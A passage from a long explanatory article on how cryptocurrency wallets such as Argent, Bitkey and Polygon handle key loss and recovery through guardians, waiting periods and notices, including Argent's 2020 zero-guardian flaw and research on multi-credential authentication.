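| **1** | The guardian | The owner or the guardian |
| **2** | Either guardian | The owner and one guardian, or both guardians |
| **3** | Two guardians | The owner and one guardian, or two guardians |

A thief who has taken the owner's key from her phone needs a guardian's help to cancel a recovery, unless the wallet has only one guardian. Argent acknowledges this exception in a footnote but considers such a theft highly unlikely. One guardian is the default, so an owner who never changes her settings has the weakest version of this protection.

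The two quorums always add up to N + 1, because one of N and N + 1 is odd and its half is rounded up. So if the minimum number of guardians start a recovery, cancelling it takes everyone else, unless one of those who signed changes sides. This helps Maria when she has lost her key, because the burglar can stop her only if every guardian who hasn't signed joins him.

The same arithmetic puts Maria at a disadvantage if a guardian is dishonest. Suppose her two guardians are Daniel and Tom. Tom can start a recovery alone, but Maria can cancel it only if she gets Daniel's signature within 36 hours. If Daniel is on a long flight and can't sign in time, she can't stop the recovery. If Tom were her only guardian, she could cancel it alone.

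Adding a second guardian therefore protects Maria better against a burglar but worse against a guardian. A third helps against both, because Tom would then need an accomplice to start a recovery, and the burglar would still need an accomplice to cancel a legitimate recovery.

If Maria is on her ten-day trek, the guardians who haven't joined a false recovery are always one signature short of cancelling it. With three guardians, for example, Tom and an accomplice can start a recovery, and Daniel alone can't supply the two signatures needed to cancel it. Adding guardians makes a false recovery harder to start, but the others still can't cancel it without Maria.

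Outsiders can also exploit the default arrangement. Wright considers a thief who moves Maria's phone number to his own SIM card, uses it to get into her email, and knows her username. If the automated guardian is her only one, he can start a recovery. Wright replies that Maria still has the app and 36 hours to cancel. But the thief now receives her text messages and can delete her email, so she depends on the third notice, a phone alert, unless she notices that her phone has lost its connection.

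### The flaw of June 2020

Early customers could use the wallet without naming a guardian if they accepted that they could never recover it. On 7 May 2020, Argent deployed new code that required ceil(N/2) signatures to start a recovery, where N was the number of guardians. A wallet with no guardians therefore required ceil(0/2) = 0 signatures, so anyone could start a recovery, name their own key as the new owner and finish the takeover 36 hours later.

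OpenZeppelin found the flaw and reported it privately on 12 June. *CVE-2020-15302 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists that an attacker could take over the wallet or prevent the owner from using it (a denial of service).

The takeover could succeed only if the owner did nothing for 36 hours. With no guardians, the cancellation quorum was ceil(1/2) = 1, so she could cancel alone. Lesuisse (2025) stresses that she only had to open the app and tap a button, in *Argent bug bounty awarded to OpenZeppelin (vulnerability fixed)*, which reproduces the company's June 2020 statement.

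However, cancelling a recovery did not end the attack, because anyone could start another at once, and each new request locked the wallet again. The lock normally stops a thief who has the owner's key from emptying the wallet while she recovers it. Here it also stopped the owner from moving her money out or adding the guardian that would have ended the attack. She would lose the wallet if she ignored a request, so an attacker could keep her cancelling them indefinitely, even without ever completing a recovery.

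A long lock could cost the owner money even if nobody stole anything. OpenZeppelin pointed out that she could not close her positions in Compound or Maker, which lend cryptocurrency against collateral. If the collateral fell in value, the lending service could sell it while she was locked out. An owner recovering her wallet after losing her phone runs the same risk, but normally only for 36 hours.

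To escape, the owner had to cancel the request and then add a guardian before the attacker's next request took effect. OpenZeppelin thought only technically skilled users could manage this. Argent does let users add a first guardian without delay. Under the usual 36-hour delay, the attacker could easily have filed another request before the guardian became active.

Network congestion would have made the race harder for the owner. Ethereum can process only a limited number of transactions at a time, so when it is busy, users pay higher fees to get theirs processed sooner. OpenZeppelin expected a sensible attacker to choose such a moment, when cancelling and adding a guardian would be slow and expensive. The owner had to get two transactions through in the right order, whereas the attacker needed only one to lock her out again. The attacker also paid fees, but far less than the tenth of the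 balance that a false claimant could forfeit in Blackshear and colleagues' scheme.

### How owners responded to the warning

OpenZeppelin counted 329 wallets at immediate risk, of which 74 held ether (Ethereum's currency) or other tokens. Together they held nearly 162 ether, worth about $37,000 at the price in Argent's statement. Lesuisse counted 61 wallets with assets and 268 without, and neither source explains the difference.

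Argent began contacting the affected owners on 13 June. Three days after OpenZeppelin's report, only 13 of the 329 wallets (4 per cent) had gained a guardian. In the same three days, 22 owners of other wallets without guardians upgraded to the faulty version and became vulnerable.

The 4 per cent figure is striking because these owners had slightly more than the 36 hours that a real claim would have given them. But they were responding to a warning rather than a live claim, and most of the wallets were empty, so their owners had little reason to act. Even if all 13 new guardians had been added to wallets with holdings, they would have protected fewer than one in five of those 74 wallets. The figure also excludes owners who moved their savings elsewhere, which Argent had offered as an alternative.

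The owners with the most to lose probably moved their money. By the time Argent was ready to act, 35 wallets still held more than $1 each, 7 ether in total, or about $1,600. Argent then used the flaw to start recoveries on these wallets before a criminal could. It planned to take control of any wallet whose owner didn't cancel, install the corrected code and return the wallet.

These were live claims, and Lesuisse reports that some owners cancelled them but doesn't say how many. Even a count would be hard to apply to theft, because Argent had told the owners in advance what it would do, and those who trusted the company had good reason to let the recovery proceed.

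Argent deployed a corrected contract on 17 June and released it with an update to the app two days later. The correction was a single check that rejects a recovery when a wallet has no guardians. Lesuisse reports that no customer lost money.

### Repeated claims by real guardians

The correction stopped strangers from filing claims, but it didn't restrict a guardian who can start a recovery alone. Under the published quorums, Tom could file a new request each time Maria and Daniel cancelled his last one. Maria's best option would be to remove him, but removal takes 36 hours, and Argent says that locking the wallet blocks a pending removal. According to Argent's page on locking, she can still remove a guardian from a locked wallet by working directly with the contract, which most people can't do.

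It is hard to write a rule on repeated recovery requests that works in every case. Zellic's *Guardians could prevent account recovery*, from a security review of a different wallet, compares two options for an owner who has lost every other way into the account. If a new request can replace an old one, dishonest guardians can keep restarting the waiting period and postpone recovery forever. If it can't, the first group's request goes through, even if that group is dishonest. The second option has no veto, because the design assumes that the owner no longer has a key to cancel with.

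### A lock that one guardian can impose

Argent also gives every guardian a quicker and much more limited power. Any one of them can lock Maria's wallet, however many guardians she has. A locked wallet can't make payments or add guardians for five days, unless any guardian unlocks it sooner.

| | Lock | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can start it** | Any guardian | Half of the guardians, rounded up |
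| **When it takes effect** | Immediately | After 36 hours |
| **What it does** | Stops payments for five days | Gives control to a new key |
| **Who can reverse it** | Any guardian | A majority of owner and guardians, but only during the wait |

If Maria's phone is stolen, she can call Daniel and have him lock the wallet. He doesn't need the other guardians' agreement, and he doesn't have to wait for a notice to go unanswered. The lock lasts five days and doesn't prevent recovery, so she can use that time to buy a phone and gather signatures. The recovery then imposes its own lock.

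Daniel can act quickly because a mistaken lock does limited harm. If Maria finds her phone, he can unlock the wallet, and she has lost only an afternoon's use of it. A malicious lock is more of a nuisance, since Tom could impose it just before she had to make a payment, but another guardian could lift it, and Tom would never gain control of the money. If an owner has only the automated guardian, Argent warns that her wallet will stay locked for the full five days, even if she finds her phone.

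The lock is also useful during the wallet's other delays. A burglar with Maria's key could try to add his friends as guardians and then use their signatures to approve payments. But a new guardian becomes active only after 36 hours, which gives someone time to lock the wallet. The same delay applies when Maria adds a trusted contact, an address she can pay without guardians' approval. It also means that if she adds Daniel as a guardian on the evening before an operation, he can't help with a recovery until the morning after the operation.

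The lock can't stop a dishonest recovery. If Tom and an accomplice start one while Maria is trekking, Daniel can freeze payments, but the 36-hour waiting period will continue.

### A cheaper route with a server's delay

Guardian recovery takes place on the Ethereum network, so it incurs fees. When Argent introduced a free alternative, it said a recovery regularly cost over $100. According to Argent, the owner may also have to deposit money in the wallet to cover the fees, which is difficult when she has just lost access to her savings.

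The alternative stores an encrypted copy of Maria's key in her Apple or Google cloud account, and Argent keeps a second key that decrypts it. To recover her key, she proves her identity by email and text message, then waits 48 hours to receive the decryption key. She can cancel through Argent's website during the wait.

The wait for cloud recovery is more like Bitwarden's than the contract's 36-hour wait, because Argent's server enforces it by withholding the decryption key. Someone who had stolen both the cloud file and that key could skip the delay. Guardian recovery replaces the owner's key, whereas cloud recovery restores the old one, so cloud recovery is a poor choice if a thief might also have the owner's key.

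### The one-week escape on Starknet

Argent later built accounts for Starknet, a network that processes transactions more cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. The security company Consensys Diligence reviewed the code in *Argent Account & Multisig for StarkNet* (Fisch and Kobakhidze, 2023). In an account with a guardian, most payments need signatures from both the owner and the guardian. The guardian is typically an online service that looks for suspicious transactions.

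If the owner or guardian disappears, the other can start an escape. The guardian's escape gives the account to a new owner's key, and the owner's replaces or removes the guardian. In the version Fisch and Kobakhidze reviewed, both escapes took seven days. The owner can override the guardian's escape by starting her own, which the guardian can't cancel.

Maria can therefore veto a dishonest guardian without gathering signatures if she acts within the week. But her trek is still too long for her to respond in time. Fisch and Kobakhidze warn that an owner who is ill or offline for just a week could lose the account to a malicious guardian.

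The rule that favours the owner also favours anyone who has her key. Suppose a burglar has Maria's phone and can use the key on it, and she has no other copy. Her guardian starts an escape to a new key, but the burglar overrides it by starting his own escape to remove the guardian. For seven days the guardian can refuse to approve his payments, but after that he can remove the guardian and spend everything. If Maria still had a copy of the key, she and the guardian could replace the key together without waiting.

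ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Argent Account Smart Contracts* (2024) states this limit as an assumption that nobody's key is leaked and lost at the same time. The Ethereum wallet handles that case better when the owner has at least two guardians, because the burglar can't cancel a recovery alone, but an honest owner can't either. Neither wallet can detect who is holding the owner's key, so the designers of both have to choose how much authority to give it.

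### Fixed periods and limits on attempts

Fisch and Kobakhidze doubted that seven days would suit every user. An owner who has lost her key wants the guardian's escape to finish quickly, but an owner whose guardian is dishonest wants as much time as possible to stop it. Maria wants the escape from a guardian to be quick if the guardian's service has shut down, because she can't make most payments without its signature, but slow if a burglar has her key and only the guardian protects her money.

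One suggestion was to let users choose the length of the waiting period based on how much they trusted the guardian and how often they checked the account. By May 2024, ChainSecurity was reviewing a version that allowed this, with a default of seven days and a minimum of ten minutes. The owner and guardian must agree to any change. Ten minutes would leave the owner almost no time to veto a recovery, so the option mainly helps owners who understand that risk.

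ChainSecurity found that changing an adjustable period could make an expired escape valid again or make a ready one expire. Argent fixed this by refusing changes to the period while an escape is in progress and by deleting expired escapes.

On Starknet, the account pays the fees for an escape even when the guardian starts it, so a malicious guardian could waste the owner's money by starting one escape after another. The 2023 version limited each party to five attempts, each with a maximum fee of 0.05 ether, which capped the guardian's waste at 0.25 ether. Replacing the guardian reset the count, so a malicious backup guardian could waste the same amount again. Argent accepted this because the damage was small.

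Consensys Diligence's *Argent Account & Argent Multisig Starknet Transaction V3 Updates* (2024) covers a further limit, which Argent added when Starknet began to accept fees in its own currency. The version ChainSecurity reviewed dropped the fixed number of attempts and required 12 hours between them. This allows more attempts over a long absence but gives the owner time to respond between them. The vulnerable Ethereum wallets of 2020 had no such interval, and even an hour would have made it much easier to cancel a claim and add a guardian.

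### Present terms

Argent now calls itself Ready and focuses on Starknet, according to *Ready Wallet*, a listing by the Ethereum project. Its older Ethereum wallet is now a separate app, Argent Ethereum Vault. As of March 2026, Argent offered it only to existing users and no longer allowed new accounts.

In June 2026, the company's help pages still listed the same quorums for starting and cancelling a recovery on Ethereum. Owners must now keep at least one guardian, so an ordinary user can't go back to having none, the arrangement that caused the 2020 flaw.

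Argent's *Key Management* describes a seven-day wait for Starknet accounts used through a web browser. During the wait, the owner receives regular emails and can stop the recovery. Regular reminders should reach more owners than a single notice. But Argent both sends the emails and acts as the guardian, so an intruder who controlled its systems might be able to start an escape and suppress the warnings. ChainSecurity advises owners to watch the account itself for escape attempts, which the network records whether or not Argent sends an email. A later version, 0.5.0, also supports several owners and guardians, according to a later ChainSecurity review.

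## Delay and notify in the Bitkey wallet

Neither Argent wallet can detect whether Maria or a burglar is using her key. Neither can Bitkey, a Bitcoin wallet from the company Block, but it requires another kind of proof when two people with valid keys disagree.

A Bitkey wallet has three keys, and any two of them can spend. Maria has one on her phone and another on a small hardware device with a fingerprint lock. Block keeps the third on its server and can't move her money with that key alone. Maria can spend without Block as long as she has both of her keys. She can also let the server co-sign small payments from her phone, up to a daily limit, so that she can leave the hardware device at home.

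### Replacing a lost key

Recovering from a lost phone usually involves no wait. When Maria sets up the wallet, the app saves an encrypted copy of her phone key in her Apple or Google account, and only her hardware device can decrypt it. If she loses the phone, she signs in to that account on a new one, taps the device against it and has both keys again.

Bitkey (2025) describes a procedure called Delay and Notify in its recovery paper. The owner has to wait when she has only one key left, either because she has lost the hardware device or because she has lost the phone and can't get into her cloud account.

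1. Maria uses her remaining key to prove to the server that she has part of the wallet, and her app and hardware device supply new keys.
2. A seven-day waiting period begins. The server sends notices through the app and by email or text message, depending on what she has set up.
3. It repeats them every two days, which makes at least five notices, counting those at the start and end.
4. If nobody cancels, Maria approves the recovery. The server adds its signature to hers, and the money moves to a new wallet that the lost key can't open.

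An owner who has lost the hardware device must buy another before she can start recovery, so the delivery time is added to the seven-day wait.

Without the wait, anyone who stole one key could get the second signature from the server and empty the wallet. Bitkey accepts that this kind of recovery gives attackers an extra route, but argues that customers are safer overall because they are less likely to lose their money by accident. Customers can't change the seven-day wait or turn the feature off.

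An owner who gets an unexpected notice can cancel the recovery in the app. The 2025 paper also describes a cancellation link in the messages. Bitkey requires every customer to register an email address or a phone number, and recommends more than one channel because text messages don't always arrive. More channels would not help Maria on her ten-day trek, because all five notices would reach her after the money was gone.

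### When a thief has the phone

Suppose a burglar takes Maria's phone and can open the Bitkey app, but her hardware device is still at home. He can spend up to the daily limit if she has set one. To get the rest, he reports the hardware device as lost and starts pairing the wallet with a Bitkey device of his own.

If Maria can still get into her cloud account, she can restore her phone key on a new phone. She then has two keys and can move all the money that evening without Block's help. But if she has forgotten her cloud password, she and the burglar have one key each.

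Bitkey tells an owner in this position to disable the old phone, install the app on a new one and start recovering the wallet with the hardware device. The app then warns her that somebody is using the old phone to replace the hardware device, and offers a button marked "Cancel conflicting recovery". If she taps it, the server cancels the burglar's recovery and turns off payments that use only the phone key. To restart a recovery, the claimant must then enter a code that the server sends to the email address or phone number on the wallet.

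Neither key has priority over the other, so whoever can read that code prevails. According to Bitkey's *I received a notification that my recovery attempt was canceled*, nobody else can cancel or start a recovery after that without access to the same channel. Maria can therefore enter the code and begin her own seven-day recovery, which the burglar cannot cancel.

The difficulty is that the burglar has her phone, which probably receives her text messages and may be signed in to her email.

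| Who can read the code | Likely result |
|---|---|
| **Only Maria** | Her recovery goes ahead and the burglar can't cancel it |
| **Only the burglar** | His recovery goes ahead and Maria can't cancel it |
| **Both** | Each can cancel the other's recovery until one of them loses access to the channel |
| **Neither** | Nobody can recover the money |

Bitkey warns about the permanent deadlock in the bottom row and says that, for the customer, it is the same as losing the money. The other results follow from its published rules. Maria's most urgent tasks are therefore outside the wallet. She should get her mobile company to move her number to a new SIM card, and change her email password from another computer.

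She is better off if the burglar takes the hardware device instead and gets past its fingerprint lock. He can start moving the wallet to his own phone, but she can still cancel the move in her app, and her phone still receives the codes.

An intruder who has Maria's email account but neither of her keys can't steal the money. But Bitkey acknowledges that he could cancel her genuine recoveries, much as Lo feared a hijacker would do at Microsoft.

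### What the server checks before it signs

The recovery paper gives the approximate logic behind these results. Before it signs any transaction, the server goes through the following checks.

1. It checks that the request comes from the right key for that kind of request.
2. If someone has started a recovery with the other key, it suspends that recovery, refuses to sign and requires an email or text code before a recovery can begin again.
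3. If a recovery is pending and the seven days have not passed, it refuses to sign.
4. If the money would leave the owner's wallet, it checks the daily limit.
5. If the request passes all these checks, it signs.

The rule about the other key covers any request, not just a rival recovery. Read literally, it would suspend Maria's recovery if the burglar tried to buy something with her phone. It would also help an honest owner who had overlooked every notice, because an ordinary phone payment would stop a thief using her hardware key. The actual code may be narrower than this summary.

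Chia, a separate cryptocurrency network, avoids a tie by ranking the keys in its vaults. If someone starts a recovery with a stolen recovery key, an owner who still has the everyday spending key can cancel it and immediately replace the recovery key. This ranking suits an owner whose recovery key is more likely to go missing than her spending key, but it helps her less if someone steals the phone that holds the spending key.

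### Whether a new request can replace an old one

Bitkey lets a conflicting request stop a pending recovery but requires more proof before another can start. Wallets that rely on guardians may have no such proof available, so they must choose between the two rules Zellic compared in its review of Biconomy's recovery module, which are to let a new request replace the pending one or to keep the pending one in place. The module originally allowed replacement, but its developers changed it to keep the pending request after discussing the question with Zellic.

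The choice matters when the owner can't cancel anything herself and enough guardians to start a recovery have turned against her.

| | A new request replaces the old one | The pending request stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest guardians** | Can displace a false request before it takes effect | Succeed if they file first, but can't stop a false request that is already pending |
| **Rogue guardians** | Can postpone a genuine recovery indefinitely | Take the account if they file first |

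The honest guardians can oppose a rogue recovery with their own request only if there are enough of them. If a recovery needs t signatures and no guardian signs for both sides, both groups can file only when the wallet has at least 2t guardians. With four guardians and a threshold of two, Daniel and a friend could oppose Tom and an accomplice. With a threshold of three, only one side could file, and three rogue guardians would win under either rule. Requiring signatures from more than half of the guardians therefore removes the dilemma, but it also makes a genuine recovery harder to arrange.

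Zellic found no strong argument for either rule, since it is hard to predict how often each situation will arise. Rogue guardians have to wait until the owner loses access, because before then she can cancel their request and remove them. But she will probably tell her guardians about the loss when she asks for their help, so Tom could be among the first to know. That favours allowing replacement, at least for long-term savings, because a stalemate leaves the money in place while the guardians argue or go to court, whereas a completed theft may be impossible to undo. Replacement is less attractive if the owner needs the money soon, since the rogue guardians could demand payment to stop interfering.

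### Six months for an heir

Bitkey also lets Maria name Daniel as a beneficiary, who can claim the whole balance after her death. He needs his own Bitkey device. The server holds a copy of Maria's phone key that only Daniel can decrypt, much as Bitwarden's server does with a vault key (Bitkey, 2025). Daniel can't see Maria's balance while he waits. After six months, the server sends him the encrypted key and will then co-sign a transfer only if the money goes to his wallet.

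The server tries to contact Maria by every method she has set up, and she can refuse the claim by tapping a banner on the app's home screen. She can also remove Daniel as a beneficiary, which cancels his claim and, unlike a refusal, stops him from filing another. If she does nothing for six months, the claim counts as valid, according to Bitkey's *Why is there a six-month waiting period*. Daniel doesn't have to show that she has died, and Bitkey's *Can a beneficiary initiate an inheritance claim before I die* confirms that he can file while she is alive.

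The six-month wait for an inheritance claim is about 26 times as long as the wait to replace a lost key. Bitkey explains that the owner starts an ordinary recovery, but the beneficiary starts an inheritance claim, and the company can't simply take the beneficiary's word. Someone replacing a lost key has already shown that they hold the other one, while Daniel has shown only that Maria once chose him as her beneficiary.

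Someone replacing a lost key claims to be Maria, while Daniel claims that she is dead. If Maria is well and somebody else asked to replace the key, she will often see a notice within a week. But a week without an answer is very weak evidence that she is dead. A long wait also usually does less harm to an heir than to an owner who needs her savings next week.

The six-month wait would protect Maria during her trek or six weeks in hospital, but if she were in a coma for seven months, Daniel could take the money while she was still alive. He also could not use the feature to pay for her care in the first few months.

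If Maria comes back after the six months have ended, she may still be able to stop the claim. According to Bitkey's *The inheritance claim has been approved*, a claim moves from pending to approved only when the beneficiary opens the app after the six months. Bitkey's *How do I cancel an inheritance claim* says that either side can cancel a pending claim, so Maria should be able to cancel until Daniel opens the app. Once Daniel has the key, she can only try to move the money before he does. Bitkey can't stop or reverse his transfer.

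Someone else may also be able to use the owner's power to refuse after she dies. Suppose Maria has died and Tom has her unlocked phone. Bitkey tells beneficiaries to confirm a cancellation with the hardware device, but its instructions include no such step for the owner, so Tom could probably decline Daniel's claim using only the phone. Bitkey's *Why was my inheritance claim canceled* acknowledges that someone with access to the owner's wallet may have cancelled the claim, and Block will not intervene for either side. Daniel would have to start a new six-month wait after each refusal, so Tom could delay him for years by declining each claim in its last week. To prevent this, Daniel would need to get the phone back or persuade a court to make Tom stop.

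Block considered an alternative in which Maria prepared transfers to her heirs in advance. A claim would move her money into a temporary wallet, and she would have a short time to take it back. Block rejected this because the transfers would not include money she received later unless she updated them, and because an heir might lose access to the receiving address over the years.

### Bugs that could have shortened the wait

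Both of Bitkey's waits depend on Block's server, which does not sign a transaction or release a key until the waiting period ends. In August 2026 Bitkey disclosed that it had found and fixed two bugs in this part of the system. One would have let a beneficiary with a modified app and a separate test account shorten the wait on an inheritance claim. The other would have let someone use a function meant for test accounts to shorten an active Delay and Notify period on another person's account.

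Bitkey says neither bug ever shortened a customer's wait, and lists the impact of both as "None". That may accurately describe what happened, but it understates what the inheritance bug could have done. An owner who had chosen the wrong heir might have lost most of the time she was counting on to refuse him.

Block has published Bitkey's code so that outsiders can look for such mistakes. However, according to the recovery paper, customers can't verify which code is running on the servers. The three-key design limits the damage, because a person who tampered with the server would still need one of Maria's own keys to take her money.

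The delay can also limit the harm from bugs elsewhere. In October 2026 Bitkey disclosed that an attacker with a radio transmitter very close to a new device could, in narrow circumstances, set a PIN on it and unlock it later. Bitkey said the attacker might then be able to start a recovery, but that the owner could cancel it when the notices arrived.

### A request that anyone can see

Many cryptocurrency wallets have a recovery phrase, a list of words, and anyone who finds it can take the money immediately. Polygon, which develops blockchain networks and wallets, offers a timed recovery in which entering a 24-word phrase only starts a 30-day wait. The claimant also names another wallet to receive the contents. The system records a fixed set of transfers on a public blockchain, and nobody can complete them until the 30 days have passed.

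A service called Watchtower emails the owner at the address she gave when she created the phrase, and sends emails more often as the deadline approaches. She can cancel the request at any time before the transfer, and changing the wallet's security configuration also invalidates it.

If the emails failed, the request would still be visible on the blockchain, but that would mainly help owners who had arranged for someone to watch for it. Polygon suggests that companies using its wallet technology run their own monitoring. Daniel could also set up an alert for Maria's address if she had told him what it was. A stranger who came across the request could not easily tell whether it was genuine or whom to warn.

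A watcher such as Daniel could tell Maria about the request but could not cancel it. If she were on her trek, she would find his message on day 10 and have 20 days left to act. If she were unconscious for six weeks, he could see the theft coming but would have no way to stop it within the system.

Once the 30 days are up, the money moves only if the claimant returns, makes the transfers and pays the network fees. This won't deter a thief, who has a strong incentive to return on time. But if he is late, the owner can still cancel, so Maria may still be able to stop him if she comes home on day 31.

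Polygon's recovery can also continue if the company's services are offline, because programs on the blockchain enforce the delay and the claimant can use a separate recovery tool. A Bitkey owner with only one key left can't recover without Block's server, since no one else can provide the second signature.

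## What a waiting period can and cannot prove about who is the owner

Argent, Bitkey and Chia each have their own rule for a dispute between two people who hold valid keys. Two papers published in December 2024 analyze how good any such rule can be. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal) covers systems that send the owner a message and wait a known time for her answer, such as a bank that emails a customer about a payment and gives her a period to abort it. *Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal) covers systems in which every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time. A waiting period can add security in the first kind of system but not in the second.

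### Sixteen scenarios

Both papers describe a contest between the real owner and an attacker, whom the system can tell apart only by the credentials they show. Each credential is safe if only the owner has it, lost if neither has it, leaked if both have it, or stolen if only the attacker has it.

Suppose Maria's account has two credentials, a password and a phone. Each can be in any of the four states, so there are 16 scenarios. A rule succeeds in a scenario if Maria wins whatever the attacker does.

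In nine of the 16 scenarios, neither credential is safe. The attacker then has everything Maria has, so he can do whatever she does, and no rule can guarantee that she wins. A rule might help in the other seven.

An immediate rule, unlike a delayed one, decides at once based on the credentials in a request. With two credentials, a password and a phone, only four such rules are worth considering: requiring either one, both, only the password, or only the phone.

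1. Somebody shows at least one credential and asks for control.
2. The system sends a notice and waits long enough for the owner to receive it and reply.
3. Anyone else who wants control shows their own credentials during the wait.
4. At the end, two credentials beat one. If each side has shown a different one, the password beats the phone. If nobody else has replied, the claimant wins.

The table shows whether Maria wins in each of the seven scenarios, assuming that she always answers in time.

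| Password / phone | Either | Both | Password alone | Delayed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe / safe** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Safe / lost** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Lost / safe** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Safe / leaked** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Leaked / safe** | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Safe / stolen** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Stolen / safe** | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** | **4** | **6** |

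A rule with no waiting period can't protect Maria from both the loss and the theft of a credential. If the system accepts either her password or her phone, she can still get in after losing her phone, but so can anyone who has guessed her password. If it requires both, someone who has only guessed her password can't get in, but neither can Maria once she has lost her phone.

The delayed rule handles both cases. After she loses the phone, she claims with her password, and nobody can present stronger credentials. If someone else claims with her password while she still has the phone, she contests the claim with both the password and the phone.

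### Why no rule can succeed in more than six

In one scenario, Maria has only her password and a burglar has only her phone. In a second, the burglar has only the password and Maria has only the phone. If each behaves in the second scenario as the other did in the first, the system receives the same messages and must make the same decision. A rule that picks Maria in the first scenario therefore picks the burglar in the second, so it can succeed in at most one of them.

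The same argument covers the other scenarios. In four of the 16, each credential is either lost or leaked, so Maria and the attacker have exactly the same credentials and the system could only guess which of them is the owner. The remaining 12 form six pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ only in that Maria and the attacker have swapped credentials. A rule can succeed in at most one scenario of each pair. The delayed rule succeeds in six, the most any rule can.

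In five of the pairs, the designer has no real choice about which scenario to win, because in one of the two the attacker has everything Maria has. The designer has to choose only in the sixth pair, the one with the burglar. Preferring the password wins the case where the phone is stolen but loses the case where the password is stolen, which is the last row of the table.

By the same argument, a rule with a waiting period can succeed in at most (4^n − 2^n)/2 scenarios when there are n credentials, while an immediate rule can succeed in at most 4^(n−1). With one credential, both limits are 1, so a wait adds nothing by this measure. With three, the limits are 28 and 16, and with many, a wait can almost double the number of scenarios in which the rule succeeds.

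In a preprint, Maram, Kelkar and Eyal (2022) describe three types of rule that are "maximally secure" for any number of credentials, because they reach the upper limit. They also show that no other types are maximally secure with up to three credentials.

### What changes when messages can be late

The delayed rule depends on knowing when to stop waiting. If Maria's reply can take any length of time, it could still be on its way after a week, or a year, of silence.

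Mouallem and Eyal prove that interaction then adds no security. Their proof converts any system that exchanges messages with the two sides into a fixed rule on the credentials shown, which succeeds in all the same scenarios and sometimes in more.

1. **Replace the conversation with one message.** Each side sends its credentials and complete instructions for what it would say at every point. The system plays out the original conversation internally, for one side at a time, as though the other side were silent.
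2. **Keep only the credentials.** Everything else in the message is public information or random, so the system can work out the instructions from the credentials.
3. **Remove chance.** The system uses a fixed series of results in place of coin tosses. A successful rule has to work however the coins fall, so it still works with these.
4. **Write down which sets of credentials win.** The system accepts those sets and rejects the rest. An extra credential never hurts, because its holder could simply leave it out.

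Most of the difficulty is in the first step, which has to show that playing out the attacker's side alone does not let him win in a scenario where the original system succeeds. Suppose it did. The original system would then have given him the account at some moment, say on day 10, without receiving anything from Maria. But her messages could have been on their way and due on day 11. The system would have had the same information up to day 10 and would still have given him the account, so it would have failed in that scenario.

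Mouallem and Eyal illustrate this with a login in which the user clicks "start", enters a password and then enters a one-time code. If neither side finishes, the system picks one at random. This login succeeds in no scenario, because a delay could always push Maria's code past the moment of decision. If the user sends everything in one message, the login succeeds in the scenario where both credentials are safe. If the system also rejects incomplete requests instead of picking a side at random, the login succeeds in three scenarios and becomes the "both" rule in the table.

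The result is about security only. Mouallem and Eyal point out that a company saves money by checking the password before it pays to text a code, and that answering an alert can be more convenient than showing two credentials every time. They classify Google's alerts about suspicious activity as interactive but without a time limit, because the user can respond at any time. They say a login that required both a password and a fingerprint could be just as secure.

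### The delayed rule without a working notice

Suppose the system keeps the delayed rule but its notices never reach Maria. Anyone who has one of her credentials can now file a claim, wait and win, however long the wait is. She is safe only if the attacker has neither credential, so the rule succeeds in three scenarios, the same three as a rule that accepts either credential immediately.

By this count, the system would do better to drop the waiting period and simply require the password, which succeeds in four scenarios. The waiting period was a reason to accept weaker evidence from a claimant, but if the owner gets no notice, the system has only that weaker evidence to rely on.

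A designer who doubts that the notices will work could compromise by accepting claims only from someone with the password, but letting someone with both the password and the phone override someone with only the password. This rule succeeds in five scenarios when Maria answers the notices and four when she doesn't. But she can't recover the account if she forgets the password and still has the phone.

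A waiting period therefore depends for its security on a reliable channel to the owner, which owners often lack. *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, by Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, evaluated the security notices and activity logs of 100 popular services and found the problems named in its title. An owner who checks the account's activity log instead of her email may do no better. *Account Security Interfaces*, a study carried out with a clinic for survivors of partner abuse, tested device lists and session logs at four major services. At all four, an attacker could either hide his visits or falsify their details.

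Maria may also lose the notification channel and a credential at the same time, for example if a burglar takes the phone that receives her text messages. The notice is then least likely to reach her in one of the situations where the delayed rule was supposed to help.

### How likely each scenario is

Counting scenarios gives equal weight to an ordinary day and a day on which somebody has stolen Maria's phone. Mouallem and Eyal therefore also assign probabilities to the states. In one of their examples, each credential has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, a 1 per cent chance of being leaked and no chance of being stolen, and what happens to one does not affect the other.

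With two such credentials, all the immediate rules fail 2 per cent of the time, even though they succeed in different numbers of scenarios. The delayed rule would fail about 0.04 per cent of the time if Maria always answered and 2 per cent if she never did, so the wait removes nearly all of the remaining risk if notices work.

Mouallem and Eyal suggest another way to reduce the failure rate, which is to add a hard-to-guess password that the owner keeps only in her head. They assume a 30 per cent chance that she forgets it and no chance that it leaks. The system would accept either this password alone or both of the regular credentials. They report that two such passwords cut the failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but their assumptions seem to give 0.6 per cent for one password and about 0.2 per cent for two.

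On these figures, the delayed rule would match one extra password only if Maria answered about 71 per cent of the notices that mattered, and would match two only if she answered about 92 per cent. The comparison is biased towards passwords, because each one opens the account on its own and real passwords do leak. Still, an owner who misses most of her email might get more protection from another password than from a waiting period, and she could use it at once in an emergency.

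Security questions, such as the name of a first pet, have the opposite weakness, because owners remember the answers but other people can often find them. Email providers used to accept the answers in place of a password. Mouallem and Eyal would require the answers as well as at least half of the regular credentials. In their example, where each answer has a 30 per cent chance of leaking, using two questions this way reduces failures about tenfold.

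No immediate rule is best in every scenario, so the choice depends on how likely each scenario is. Mouallem and Eyal found near-best rules for up to 12 credentials with a search program that starts with the most likely scenarios and ignores those too rare to matter. But they know of no public statistics on how often people lose credentials or have them stolen. Their percentages are useful for comparing designs, but don't measure the risk to any actual account.

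### Notices that an intruder cannot remove

Maram and colleagues recommend "sticky" messages for security notices, presumably meaning messages that an intruder can't delete. A thief who controls Maria's mailbox can delete an ordinary warning before she sees it. If the warning had to stay in her inbox until the waiting period ended, she would have a chance to see it when she next opened her mail.

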